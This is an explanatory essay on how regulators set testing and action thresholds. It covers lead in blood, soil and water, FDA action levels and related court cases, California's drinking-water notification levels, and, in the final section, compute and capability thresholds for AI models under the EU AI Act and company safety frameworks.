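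### Testing until the answer is clear

Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds are for a single test, but investigators can often repeat a test. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for when to stop testing, which also has two boundaries, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The investigator calculates after each result how many times more likely all the results so far would be if the danger were real than if it were not. The investigator concludes that the danger is real if this ratio reaches the upper boundary, concludes that it is not if the ratio reaches the lower boundary, and tests again if the ratio is between them.

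If the tolerated false positive rate is α and the tolerated false negative rate is β, the boundaries are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). If both rates are 5%, these are 19 and 1/19. Each positive result from a 90% accurate test multiplies the ratio by 9, and each negative result divides it by 9. Testing therefore stops when there are two more results of one kind than of the other, which takes 2.4 tests on average. With a 60% accurate test, each result changes the ratio only by a factor of 1.5, so the difference has to reach eight, which takes about 37 tests on average. At a cost of 1 each, those tests would cost far more than the 4.76 that perfect information is worth in the example.

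Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. Users of the method must still choose which error rates to tolerate, whereas Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds follow directly from the consequences of each mistake.

A Bayesian version of sequential testing combines the two approaches by assigning a loss to each observation and each kind of error. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview that draws on a 1949 proof by Arrow and colleagues, shows that further testing is worthwhile only while the probability is within a certain interval. The interval contains the single threshold that would apply without further testing, R / (R + B) in the notation used here.

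These calculations assume that the errors in successive results are independent. Two short radon tests in the same mild week may both be too low because of the weather, so the second adds less evidence than the calculations imply.

### Disputed values, unknown errors and other people's costs

The model requires a value for B, which often means putting a price on a life. Price and Gelman calculate that EPA's radon level of 4 pCi/L implies about $200,000 per life saved, and that Canada's level at the time, 20 pCi/L, implied $22,000. American agencies now commonly use $10 million or more. At that value, almost any house above 2 pCi/L would need a system, because Price and Gelman assume a system reduces radon to 2 pCi/L.

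People may also disagree about what the decision should achieve. In *Tiered Chemical Testing*, Yokota, Gray and colleagues (2004) studied an EPA programme that asked manufacturers to test 23 chemicals in stages for risks to children. The best testing strategy depended on whether the regulator wanted the greatest net benefit, the strictest controls whose benefits exceeded their costs, or the strictest feasible controls whenever the cancer risk was above a set level.

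Wrong estimates of a test's error rates can lead an assessor to set the upper threshold dangerously high. Suppose an assessor believes that a test misses 10% of dangerous cases when it really misses 40%. If the chance of danger is 20% before the test, the assessor will think that a negative result reduces that chance to 2.7% and will decide not to act. The true figure is 10%, which is high enough to justify acting. This mistake is hard to notice when nobody knows how often a test misses dangerous cases, as with many evaluations of AI models.

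Even correct error rates can mislead if the model treats them as fixed. Many tests give a number, and the user chooses the cut-off above which the result counts as positive. A high cut-off helps avoid false alarms when danger is unlikely, while a low one makes a negative result more convincing when danger is likely. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this flexibility leads to too little testing.

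The model also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears or receives them. This matters little for homeowners deciding about radon, who pay for the system and breathe the cleaner air. But if a company pays to clean up a site and its neighbours suffer most of the harm, the company will favour higher thresholds. If it bears only a fifth of the harm in the original example, B falls from 100 to 20. It would start testing at 3.2% instead of 0.7%, and would act without a test above 68% instead of 30%. A regulator who wants the company to use the lower thresholds has to require it to test and act at those levels, or make it pay for the harm to its neighbours.

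## Lead: one hazard with many numbers

Researchers have found effects such as lower test scores in children at the lowest blood lead levels they have studied, so no measurement shows that a child's exposure is harmless. The calculations for testing and acting therefore don't suit lead, because they treat danger as either present or absent and assume that a good enough test can rule it out. American agencies still have to decide which gardens to investigate, which water systems must change their treatment and which children need follow-up. They have set separate numbers for blood, soil and water, each based on different reasoning.

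### Blood: a percentile instead of a safe level

In 1991 the CDC set a "level of concern" for children of 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). The phrase implied that results below 10 were no cause for concern, which later research made hard to defend. EPA's *Updated Residential Soil Lead Guidance for CERCLA Sites and RCRA Corrective Action* (2024) reviews the evidence. In 2012 the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, found sufficient evidence linking levels below 5 µg/dL to lower IQ, worse school results and attention problems. In 2020 ATSDR reviewed 694 epidemiological studies, some of which suggested effects on children's thinking below 1 µg/dL.

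The CDC replaced the level of concern with a reference value of 5 µg/dL in 2012 and lowered that value to 3.5 µg/dL in 2021. The consultancy Gradient explains in *US EPA Updates Soil Lead Guidance for CERCLA Sites and RCRA Corrective* (2024) that the reference value, the 97.5th percentile of blood lead levels in young American children, is neither health-based nor regulatory.

A percentile identifies the most exposed children, whatever the overall level of exposure. If every child's blood lead halved or doubled, a value recalculated in the same way would halve or double too, and one child in 40 would still exceed it. Doctors would therefore flag no more children after a doubling than before. The method is a sensible way to direct a limited number of inspectors to the children who need them most, but it does not measure the harm lead is doing.

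Doctors generally consider chelation, in which a drug binds lead so that the body can excrete it, at 45 µg/dL or more, nearly 13 times the reference value. The threshold is this high because the drugs have side effects and do little for children with less lead. Rogan and colleagues (2001) gave the drug succimer or a placebo to 780 children with levels between 20 and 44 µg/dL. The drug lowered their blood lead but did not improve their scores on tests of thinking and behaviour. A child at 30 µg/dL is in serious danger, but the useful intervention is to find and remove the source of the lead.

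### Soil: working back from a blood target

EPA cannot use its usual soil equation for lead because that equation starts from a reference dose, and lead has none. In *Revised Interim Soil Lead Guidance for CERCLA Sites and RCRA Corrective Action* (1994), EPA started instead from a blood lead level of 10 µg/dL. It used a computer model that estimates young children's lead intake from soil, dust, air, water, food and paint, and how much blood lead varies between children with similar exposure. Assuming ordinary amounts of lead from other sources, EPA calculated that a typical child would have no more than a 5% chance of exceeding that level at a soil concentration of 400 parts per million (ppm, equivalent to milligrams per kilogram in soil).

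EPA called for a site study when soil lead exceeded 400 ppm. It reported that when investigators put local data into the model, some sites had preliminary cleanup goals above 800 ppm, and cost or feasibility could raise the final level further. EPA's separate guidance on lead-based paint hazards was meant for ordinary homes that might never get a detailed study. It recommended limited controls between 400 and 5,000 ppm, depending on conditions, and permanent abatement of the soil above 5,000 ppm.

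Once scientists had found harm below 10 µg/dL, the 1994 target looked weak. The current version of the model predicts a median blood lead of 2.3 µg/dL for children living on soil with 200 ppm, with 5% of them above 5 µg/dL. Those two figures imply a geometric standard deviation of about 1.6, because

2.3 × 1.6^1.645 = about 5

With the same spread, a group of children who barely met the 1994 target would have a median of 4.6 µg/dL, and about 43% of them would be above 5 µg/dL.

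In January 2024 EPA therefore cut the screening level to 200 ppm, or 100 ppm where children also had another identified source of lead, such as a lead water pipe or old paint. It derived the 100 ppm level from a target blood lead level of 3.5 µg/dL, although it had not evaluated the model at targets below 5 µg/dL. EPA also lowered the removal management level, which it uses to help choose sites for quick interventions, to 200 ppm. In October 2025 it replaced this guidance with *Residential Lead Directive for CERCLA Sites and RCRA Hazardous Waste Cleanup Program* (2025), which keeps 200 ppm for screening, drops the 100 ppm option and raises the removal management level to 600 ppm.

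| Guidance in force | Screening level, ppm | Removal management level, ppm | Blood level that at most 5% of children should exceed, µg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 400 | 400 | 10 |
| From January 2024 | 200, or 100 with another source | 200 | 5, or 3.5 with another source |
| From October 2025 | 200 | 600 | 5 |

A garden with 300 ppm of lead passed before 2024. Under the 2024 guidance it exceeded both levels, and since October 2025 it has fallen between the two levels, where EPA may investigate but has less reason to dig out the soil soon. Neither number is a default cleanup level. Borst (2025), in *EPA eases lead benchmarks for cleaning up polluted tracts*, describes the change as relaxing a "cleanup standard", but explains that EPA decides how clean the soil must be site by site. However, according to the consultancy Trihydro's *Soil Sampling*, regulators frequently adopt screening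 levels as cleanup levels.

### Were the reasons for 600 ppm good ones?

EPA's announcement blamed the 2024 guidance for "analysis paralysis". According to the directive, regional offices had to decide whether each community had another source of lead before they could choose a screening level, and EPA found that this led to inconsistent decisions. The 100 ppm level was also below the background concentration in many cities and old mining areas, just as the arsenic screening level is below the background concentration in ordinary soil. The 2024 guidance already told regional offices not to set cleanup levels below background, but they still had to investigate every property where soil lead exceeded 100 ppm.

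EPA also objected that using 200 ppm for both purposes gave no guidance on which properties to clean first, since a garden with 210 ppm and one with 3,000 ppm both exceeded the limit. This is a good argument for setting two levels, but it doesn't show that the upper one should be 600 ppm. EPA chose three times the screening level because that is its standard approach for other contaminants. For a chemical with a reference dose, a child who takes in three times that dose may still be within the safety margin. Lead has no reference dose and no known safe level, so tripling the screening level gives less assurance of safety.

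The model predicts a median blood lead of 1.7 µg/dL at 100 ppm and 2.3 at 200. A rough linear extrapolation to the upper number, 600 ppm, gives a median of about 4.7, which would put about 45% of children above 5 µg/dL. The share may be lower, because children absorb a smaller fraction of the lead when they swallow more of it, but it would still be several times EPA's target of 5%.

The National Center for Healthy Housing (2026), an advocacy group, objects that children near soil with between 200 and 600 ppm of lead will lose the interim protection they used to get while EPA investigates. It wants EPA to return the removal management level to 200 ppm, or failing that, to the earlier 400 ppm. EPA's directive lets regional offices adjust the levels case by case and encourages measures such as covering the soil and advising families. These measures could protect the children at low cost, but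 that depends on how early regional offices use them. A full site study can take years, and young children are most vulnerable during that time.

### Water: a number based on what treatment can achieve

Most lead in drinking water enters after the water leaves the treatment plant, from service lines (the pipes between the main and a building), solder and taps. The amount varies from house to house and day to day. EPA concluded in 1991 that it could not set an ordinary limit for lead at the tap, and instead required water systems to make their water less corrosive, for example by adjusting its acidity.

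Designing such treatment takes expertise that small systems often lack, so EPA wanted to spare them a detailed study if their lead was already low. It set an action level of 15 micrograms per litre (µg/L), which a system exceeds if the 90th percentile of lead levels in its tap samples is higher. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations for Lead and Copper* (2024) explains that the number came from data on 50 medium-sized systems, only 11 of which had lead service lines. EPA judged 15 µg/L to be "generally representative" of systems with effective corrosion control. EPA's health goal for lead in water is zero, and the action level was never an estimate of what is safe to drink.

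Under the 1991 rule, a system that exceeded the action level had to educate the public, work on its corrosion control and, in some cases, replace 7% of its lead service lines a year. Exceeding the level was not itself a violation. EPA now gives a system with lead pipes about 30 months to build a test rig from old pipes and study treatments in it, then another 30 months to install the treatment that works best. Exceeding the action level therefore leads first to an evaluation, but the limit still counts as an action level because the system must also act to reduce exposure.

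In 2021 EPA added a "trigger level" of 10 µg/L, below the action level of 15 µg/L, so that systems would prepare before they exceeded the action level. Above 10 µg/L, a small or medium system without corrosion control had to recommend a treatment to the state, but did not have to study it unless its lead later exceeded the action level. Larger systems had to agree on a goal for replacing lead pipes, and above 15 µg/L they had to replace at least 3% of the pipes a year.

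The 2024 rule abolished the trigger level and lowered the action level to 10 µg/L. EPA's reasons for dropping the trigger level included complexity and the difficulty of explaining two lead levels to the public. The trigger level was also less needed because the new rule requires systems to replace all the lead pipes they control, generally within ten years, regardless of lead levels in tap samples. A voluntary goal for replacing the same pipes would have been redundant.

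EPA based the new action level on far more data than it had in 1991. For each of 6,551 systems, it took the highest 90th percentile lead level reported between 2012 and 2020 and adjusted it for stricter sampling. The table shows the share of systems that would meet each possible action level.

| Type of system | 15 µg/L or less | 10 µg/L or less | 5 µg/L or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion control, no lead service lines | 95% | 92% | 82% |
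| Corrosion control and lead service lines | 73% | 60% | 38% |
| Lead service lines, no corrosion control | 80% | 64% | 37% |

EPA rejected 5 µg/L mainly because well under half of the treated systems with lead pipes would meet it. It rejected 15 µg/L because most systems could achieve lower levels, and the law requires as much health protection as is feasible. The table doesn't establish that 60% is enough and 38% is too few, so the choice of 10 µg/L rests partly on judgement.

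Some commenters on the proposal argued that past results understate what treatment can do, because the old rule gave systems little reason to go far below 15 µg/L. This objection is strong, since a number based on past performance tends to preserve it. EPA replied that real results were the best data available, that laboratory studies predict tap levels poorly, and that stronger treatment can increase other contaminants. Systems with lead pipes do about as well without corrosion control as with it, probably because those that never installed it have less corrosive water to begin with. The table therefore shows what treated systems have achieved but cannot settle how much further lead levels could fall with better treatment.

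The 2024 rule still has a lower tier, although EPA does not call it one, at 5 µg/L, the lowest lead level that laboratories can reliably measure. A system at or below that level for two sampling periods in a row may cut its sampling to once every three years, whereas one between 5 and 10 µg/L has to sample more often at first. A large system without corrosion control must start work on it if it exceeds 5 µg/L, so for such a system this level prompts an evaluation well before the action level, much as the trigger level would have done.

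Under the timetable EPA published in October 2024, water systems must comply with the new rule from November 2027. Until then they follow the pre-2021 rule, with its action level of 15 µg/L, plus a few later duties such as listing their lead pipes and telling the public within 24 hours if they exceed the action level. This arrangement began on 16 October 2024, the day the rest of the 2021 rule would have taken effect, so under this timetable no water system ever has to respond to the trigger level.

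### Ten taps and one bad result

Suppose a water system samples ten taps and finds lead levels of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 40 µg/L. The 90th percentile of ten results is the ninth lowest, so it is 12 µg/L.

| Rule | What the system must do at 12 µg/L | What the home at 40 µg/L gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Nothing new, since 12 is below the action level of 15 | Its test result and advice on lead |
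| 2021 | Prepare for treatment, since 12 is above the trigger level of 10 but below the action level of 15 | Its result, follow-up sampling and a search for the cause, known as "find-and-fix" |
| 2024 | Notify the public and begin or improve treatment, since 12 is above the action level of 10 | Its result and a similar investigation, which any tap above 10 prompts |

The home at 40 µg/L has no effect on the first of these duties. If its result were 400 µg/L, the 90th percentile would still be 12. If the second-highest tap had 9 µg/L instead of 12, the system would be below even the new action level, with the same water in the worst home. For this reason, several commenters on the 2024 rule wanted a higher percentile or the highest single result. EPA replied that lead levels vary so much that one tap may reveal little about the whole system, and that the purpose is to judge the system's treatment.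 It kept the 90th percentile because that is easy to calculate and systems have used it for decades.

That answer is reasonable for treatment decisions, provided that something else protects the household. The 2024 rule protects households more than the 1991 rule did. Systems must investigate any result above 10 µg/L, even if the system as a whole is below the action level, and if the home has a lead service line, the system generally has to replace it within ten years of the compliance date. But the lead may come from old pipes or a tap inside the house, which the replacement programme does not cover. One high result also does not entitle the family to a filter. Systems have to make filters available to everyone only after exceeding the action level three times in five years, although they must also supply them to homes where they replace or disturb a lead pipe.

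Where and how a system samples can matter as much as the action level. The 2024 rule directs systems to sample homes with lead pipes where there are any. At those homes, the system must test the first litre from the tap, which has been standing in the building's plumbing, and the fifth, which has been standing in the service line. It then uses the higher result. A town switching from an older sampling plan might find 8 µg/L in the first litre and 14 µg/L in the fifth at many homes, and so go from below the action level to above it even though its water had not changed.

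### One child, several sources

EPA knew in 1994 that soil was one of several sources of lead, because early findings from a project in Baltimore, Boston and Cincinnati showed that paint and household dust contributed heavily to children's blood lead. The soil model assumes typical amounts of lead from other sources, so it underestimates the blood lead of a child whose home has peeling paint or a lead pipe. That is why EPA used 100 ppm for such places in 2024.

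Suppose a three-year-old plays in a garden whose soil contains 180 ppm of lead, drinks tap water with 9 µg/L of lead from a lead pipe, and lives in a home with old paint. Under the 2024 soil guidance, either the pipe or the paint would have lowered the screening level to 100 ppm, so EPA would have looked at the garden. Under the 2025 directive, soil below 200 ppm generally needs no further action. The lead in the tap water is below the level that prompts an investigation, and under the 2024 water rule the system could have until late 2037 to replace the pipe.

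EPA justifies the 2025 approach by saying that other programmes deal with paint and pipes, and that a committee of senior officials will coordinate them. This is partly reasonable, since digging up the garden would not remove the paint, and EPA's cleanup programmes have very little authority over paint indoors. But the approach works only if another programme reaches the house. Only a blood test measures lead from every source, including food. Under the CDC's advice, a result of 5 µg/dL would prompt a search for the cause, but by then the child has already absorbed the lead.

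EPA's soil target allows 5% of children at a site to have blood lead above 5 µg/dL, while the CDC recommends follow-up from 3.5 µg/dL. EPA could therefore consider a neighbourhood's soil protective even though many children there needed follow-up. If the neighbourhood just met the soil target, the spread in blood lead implied by EPA's model would put about 19% of its children above 3.5 µg/dL. In the survey from which the CDC derived that value, 2.5% of American children exceeded it.

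## Legal force and changes of function

EPA calls its soil lead level of 200 ppm a screening level, but a state regulator can adopt the same number as a cleanup standard. The agency that issues a number has little control over how others use it. A legislature may make an advisory level legally binding, a landowner may clean up to a screening level because studying the site would cost more, and a company may treat an action level as permission for any contamination below it. The reasoning behind the original number may not justify these new uses.

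### When a court found that advice was binding

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets "action levels" for contaminants that food producers can't entirely avoid. One of them covers aflatoxins, cancer-causing poisons from moulds that grow on corn and other crops. In the 1980s the level for corn was 20 parts per billion, and FDA could take enforcement action against a producer who sold corn above it. FDA had set this level without first publishing a proposal and considering public comments, steps that American law requires for binding rules.

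A group of organisations and citizens led by the Community Nutrition Institute sued, arguing first that the food law required a formal "tolerance", a limit set by regulation. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1986 because the law was ambiguous and FDA's interpretation was rational enough. The case then returned to the appeals court, which had to decide whether the action level was in effect a binding rule.

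FDA said the level was only a statement of its enforcement policy and bound nobody. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges disagreed in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). FDA had written in its own regulation that food at an action level "will be deemed to be adulterated", the legal term for food that is unlawful to sell because of what it contains. FDA also had a procedure for exempting food above the level, and producers would not need exemptions if the level bound nobody. It had also told South Carolina's agriculture department that corn above 20 ppb would be subject to condemnation if shipped outside an approved plan.

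FDA's best argument was that it could not win a case simply by showing that corn exceeded 20 ppb, because it still had to prove with scientific evidence that the corn was adulterated. The dissenting judge, Kenneth Starr, found this decisive because, in his view, a rule has the force of law only if breaking it is enough to lose the case. The majority agreed that the level did not fully bind producers, but concluded that FDA had bound itself. FDA had conceded that it would struggle to persuade a court to punish anyone for shipping corn with less than 20 ppb. The court struck down the level because FDA had issued a binding rule without inviting comments.

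Starr's test is easier to apply, but it depends only on what happens in court. If FDA would seize corn at 21 ppb but not at 19, a producer has to treat 20 ppb as a limit, whatever FDA would need to prove at trial. Starr conceded that common sense supported the majority's approach. The ruling was narrow, and FDA could still use informal action levels as long as it remained free to depart from them.

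In 1990 FDA recast its action levels as guidelines for deciding when to prosecute, according to Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*. Its amended regulation, in the eCFR's *Title 21*, describes an action level as a level at which food "may be regarded as adulterated". A separate "regulatory limit" marks the level at which food is adulterated, and FDA can set one only by regulation. FDA must invite public comment on each new action level, but may do so after setting it.

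FDA did not make the change from "will" to "may" in all of its publications. Its *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000), which is still on its website, describes action levels as limits at or above which FDA "will take legal action". The court had cited almost the same sentence, from a 1980 edition, as a sign that the levels were binding. The aflatoxin level for food is still 20 ppb. FDA may use more discretion than the list suggests, but a producer who reads the list would reasonably take 20 ppb as a limit.

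### How Virginia turned FDA's advice into law

FDA's *Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food* (2025) covers food intended for children under two. It sets levels of 20 ppb for dry infant cereals and single-ingredient root vegetables, and 10 ppb for most other processed baby food. FDA chose these levels because it considered them achievable for manufacturers that take measures to control lead. Like the action level for lead in water, they are not estimates of a safe dose. When a food reaches one of these levels, FDA will consider other factors, such as its confidence in the measurement, before deciding whether to take enforcement action.

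Virginia has since made the levels binding. Since January 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Baby Food Protection Act* has prohibited the sale of baby food in which a toxic heavy metal exceeds "the limits established by the FDA". The Virginia Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services interprets these limits as FDA's action levels. In FoodNavigator-USA's *Virginia becomes third state to mandate baby food heavy metal testing* (2026), the food lawyer Jessica O'Connell contrasts this with California's law, which also requires monthly testing and publication of the results. In California, a product is unlawful if its manufacturer fails to test it or disclose the results, but not solely because a result is high.

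FDA treats its action level for lead as one factor in its decisions, but Virginia's ban depends on that number alone. Suppose a laboratory measures 10.5 ppb of lead in a pear purée, give or take about 1 ppb. FDA could decide that the result is too uncertain to justify enforcement. Virginia's ban does not mention measurement error, so a shop that sells the purée risks breaking the law, although officials might choose not to pursue it. If the ban also covers levels that FDA sets later, FDA could change what is legal in Virginia by publishing new guidance. Virginia's legislators voted for the ban, however, which gives it a democratic basis that the aflatoxin level lacked.

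Whether such laws cover action levels depends on their wording. Virginia's labelling rule refers separately to "an action level, regulatory limit, or tolerance", so a manufacturer could argue that the word "limits" in the ban does not include action levels. The Vermont Legislature's *H.536* (2026), which both chambers passed, bans baby food above FDA's "regulatory limits". Read literally, that ban would not cover the 2025 lead levels, because they are action levels. Proposals in New York and Michigan would also ban products above established limits, according to OFW Law's *The 2026 Landscape of State Baby Food & Infant Formula Legislation*.

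### When meeting the number is cheaper than an evaluation

A screening level can become a cleanup standard without any change in the law. Environmental Protection's *Standardizing the standards*, a 1999 trade magazine article, explains the appeal of using screening levels this way. Companies had to negotiate cleanup levels for federally supervised sites with EPA, often based on a long risk assessment. The hazardous-waste programme had often required them to clean up to background concentrations or detection limits, which most sites could not reach. A published table lets an owner simply compare the site's data with a number. The article quotes EPA as saying that soil screening levels "are not national cleanup standards", but it also calls EPA's guidance a roadmap to cleanup levels and expresses hope that such tables will lead to national standards.

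Its example is a steel plant where investigators drilled 63 borings and analysed more than 200 soil samples. In 159 of them, contamination exceeded twice the natural background or, for synthetic chemicals, the detection limit. EPA had agreed to the company's proposal to set both the area of concern and the cleanup levels using risk-based numbers, including EPA's soil screening levels. Only 17 samples exceeded those numbers, most of them slightly, and EPA decided that the plant needed no further action.

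The new use of the screening levels saved the company work because the older standards were stricter. EPA also used its judgment at the end and did not treat the 17 results as breaches, though it could have. At other sites, the same change could lead owners to dig up soil that would not need removal under a full assessment. One case cannot establish how often that happens. The consultancy Trihydro states that regulators "frequently" adopt screening levels as cleanup levels, but this is not a measured rate.

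It is possible to work out where it is most likely. An evaluation saves an owner money only if

cost of evaluation < chance that it makes cleanup unnecessary × cost of cleanup

Suppose a site assessment costs $60,000 and delays a building project by six months at $10,000 a month, for a total cost of $120,000. It has a 70% chance of showing that no cleanup is needed. If removing the soil would cost $80,000, the assessment would save only $56,000 in removal costs on average, so the owner should remove the soil without it. If removal would cost $2 million, the assessment would save $1.4 million on average and be worth doing. The two options cost the same on average when removal costs about $171,000.

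Owners of small sites may therefore treat the screening level as a cleanup standard even though no official has told them to. In the illustration, seven out of ten of these cleanups are unnecessary, but removing the soil is still the cheaper policy. Lowering the cost of assessment would prevent more unnecessary cleanups than repeating that screening levels are not cleanup standards.

The result is harder to defend when whoever insists on the number does not pay for the cleanup. A bank that lends against the land could lose money if contamination later reduces its value, but gains nothing if the owner avoids an unnecessary excavation, so it has a reason to demand soil below the screening level even on a large site, where an assessment would be the better choice. A regulator may have a similar incentive, since a regulator who approves a higher level for one site can be blamed if the assessment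 turns out to be wrong.

### When an action level becomes a permission

An action level can also lead people to accept contamination below it. The Supreme Court wrote in its 1986 decision that by setting one, FDA "essentially assures food producers" that it ordinarily won't enforce the law against them below that level. FDA's policy guide on pesticide residues likewise describes an action level as the level below which the agency chooses not to take enforcement action. Under its regulations, however, action levels do not permit avoidable contamination, and manufacturers must reduce contamination to the lowest level currently feasible. These positions are legally consistent because FDA can decline to prosecute something that remains unlawful. But a producer who expects no penalty below 20 ppb has little reason to reduce contamination from 19 ppb to 5 ppb.

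After bad harvests, FDA sometimes let producers mix corn above the 20 ppb action level for aflatoxin with cleaner corn until the blend was acceptable, so producers could use the level as a target. For example, mixing one tonne at 60 ppb with 2.7 tonnes at 5 ppb gives about 20 ppb. Blending lowers the highest dose anyone receives, but people and animals eat the same total amount of aflatoxin as they would if all the corn were sold unmixed. If the extra cancer risk is proportional to dose, blending does not change the expected number of cancers among the people who eat the corn.

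The Community Nutrition Institute also challenged this practice. The government conceded that blending contaminated feed left the final product adulterated, but all three judges of the D.C. Circuit held that courts could not review FDA's decision not to enforce. FDA's list from 2000 prohibits blending and treats the final product as unlawful whatever its concentration. This formally closes the loophole, but an inspector who tests only the final product can't tell a blend at 19 ppb from unblended corn at the same level.

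### California's two levels for drinking water

California attaches different duties to two levels, so a water system can have obligations even when a result is below the upper one. The California State Water Board's *Drinking Water Notification Levels* explains the scheme, which is mainly for chemicals without a legal limit. If a result exceeds the notification level, the system must tell its governing body and the local governments it serves. If the result also exceeds the higher response level, the board recommends taking the well or other source out of service. Until 2004 the board called notification levels "action levels", although they mainly prompt disclosure.

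For effects other than cancer, the response level is ten times the notification level or the concentration that protects health. For carcinogens, it corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000, which is 100 times a notification level set at a risk of one in a million. For the solvent stabiliser 1,4-dioxane, the response level is only 35 times the notification level, because the notification level corresponds to a risk of nearly three in a million.

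A state law adds stricter duties for PFAS, as the table shows.

| Result | Most chemicals | PFAS, for systems under a state monitoring order |
|---|---|---|
| Below the notification level | No duty under this scheme | Report any confirmed detection in the annual report to customers |
| Above the notification level | Must notify governing bodies; advised to tell customers | Must notify governing bodies and report the result to customers |
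| Above the response level | Advised to stop using the source, or tell customers why it remains in use | Must stop using the source, treat or blend the water, or notify the public within 30 days |

Exceeding the two levels also takes different amounts of evidence. For PFOS, one of the most common PFAS, the California State Water Board (2025) set a notification level of 4 nanograms per litre (ng/L), which is compared with a single confirmed finding, and a response level of 40 ng/L, which is compared with a running annual average. If a well's quarterly results are 20, 30, 40 and 60 ng/L, each is above the notification level, but their average of 37.5 is below the response level. If the next result is 60, the running average rises to 47.5 and the stricter duties begin. Averaging avoids closing a well because of one unusual sample, but here it also delays the response to a rising trend.

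A result below the response level can still exceed a legal limit. Best Best & Krieger's *California State Water Resources Control Board Issues New and Revised PFAS Advisory* lists a federal limit for PFOS of 4 ng/L, the same as California's notification level. A well that averages 37.5 ng/L is below California's response level but at more than nine times the federal limit. Water systems do not have to meet the federal limit until 2029 at the earliest. A utility would mislead its customers if it told them only that the water was "below the response level".

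The PFAS law lets a water system that exceeds the response level notify the public instead of reducing exposure. The scheme relies partly on the pressure these notices create. When a system keeps using a source above the response level, the board recommends quarterly notices sent directly to customers, including renters, workers and students who don't receive a water bill. The board also advises monthly sampling, and may inform the public itself if the system refuses to.

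California can also move a contaminant from an advisory level to a legal limit through its regulatory process, and has done so for 40 of the 93 contaminants that have had notification levels since the early 1980s. Since 2021 the board has had to publish the studies behind a proposed notification or response level and discuss it at a public meeting. So while the levels are still advisory, they get some of the public scrutiny that was missing when FDA set its aflatoxin level.

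### Objections to publishing two numbers

When a chemical has two official numbers, each side in a dispute can quote the one that suits it. A utility can point to the response level while its opponents point to the notification level, and residents may reasonably conclude that the experts disagree. This is partly why EPA abolished its trigger level for lead in water.

However, people misread single numbers too, as parents did with Japan's 20 mSv level after the Fukushima accident. Bloomberg Law's *Baby Food Makers Get Lead Level Limits in Final FDA Guidance* (2025) calls FDA's non-binding levels "limits" and the "maximum amount" of lead in baby food. These cases don't show how common misreading is or whether having two numbers makes it worse. FDA says its baby-food levels are not meant to guide consumers' choices, but the state laws require codes on some packages that link to test results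 and FDA's information. Some shoppers will probably use the levels to choose between products anyway.

A more serious objection is that the middle zone gives anyone who would have to pay for an intervention a reason to prolong the evaluation. If postponing a cleanup saves a company $10,000 a month, a $50,000 study that delays it by a year leaves the company $70,000 better off, even if the study produces no useful information. California's notification level prompts disclosure but sets no deadline for reducing the contamination, so a well with a steady 30 ng/L of PFOS could remain in the middle zone for years, until the federal limit takes effect.

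A deadline for the evaluation helps only if missing it has consequences. The regulator could require a company that misses the deadline to act as if the contamination were above the action level. The company could then no longer postpone the cost of cleanup by leaving the study unfinished. Interim protection, such as filters for households on a contaminated well, limits the harm during the study. The company also pays for this protection, so it has even less reason to delay.

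Unequal treatment is harder to remedy because some owners can afford much better evaluations than others. The steel company could pay for 63 borings and argue that its plant needed no cleanup, but the owner of a small garage with the same contamination might have to remove the soil because that would cost less than an assessment. Regulators could reduce this gap by paying for assessments of small sites or offering a simple standard method.

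With a single number, the regulator would treat both owners alike but ignore real differences in exposure between sites. The case for two numbers therefore depends on whether the regulator can carry out or check the evaluations that the lower number triggers. If it lacks the staff, cases between the two numbers will wait, and one action level with a clear duty would protect people better.

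## Evaluation and action thresholds now used for AI

Governments have so far set legal thresholds mainly for the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can count before anyone has tested the model. They leave it to AI companies to set thresholds for a model's capabilities, run most of the tests and decide how to respond to the results.

### Compute, capability, alert and risk thresholds

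Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, through repeated calculation. A compute threshold is a number of those calculations. For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024), which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

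A capability threshold describes an ability in words, such as helping someone with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. Developers test for the ability and set an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold that serves as a warning. A risk threshold combines likelihood and severity. For example, it might prohibit a model from adding more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

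AI developers have no equivalent of EPA's slope factor for estimating deaths from a test score. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a rough calculation of this kind for cyberattacks. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the final damage. For each attack, one or two experts estimated how much each stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could automate. Google did not attempt such estimates for AI that speeds up AI research, because the dangers are abstract and there are no past cases to learn from.

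Even a single company can use different thresholds for the severity of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would meet only the second definition. Neither definition includes a probability, which a risk threshold also needs.

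### What the law attaches to compute

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers can usually predict when they will cross it. For example, 10,000 modern AI chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵.

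A provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments with the notification, but it has to show that its model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it does not present systemic risks. For example, a company whose large training run went badly might submit test results far below those of the leading models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands.

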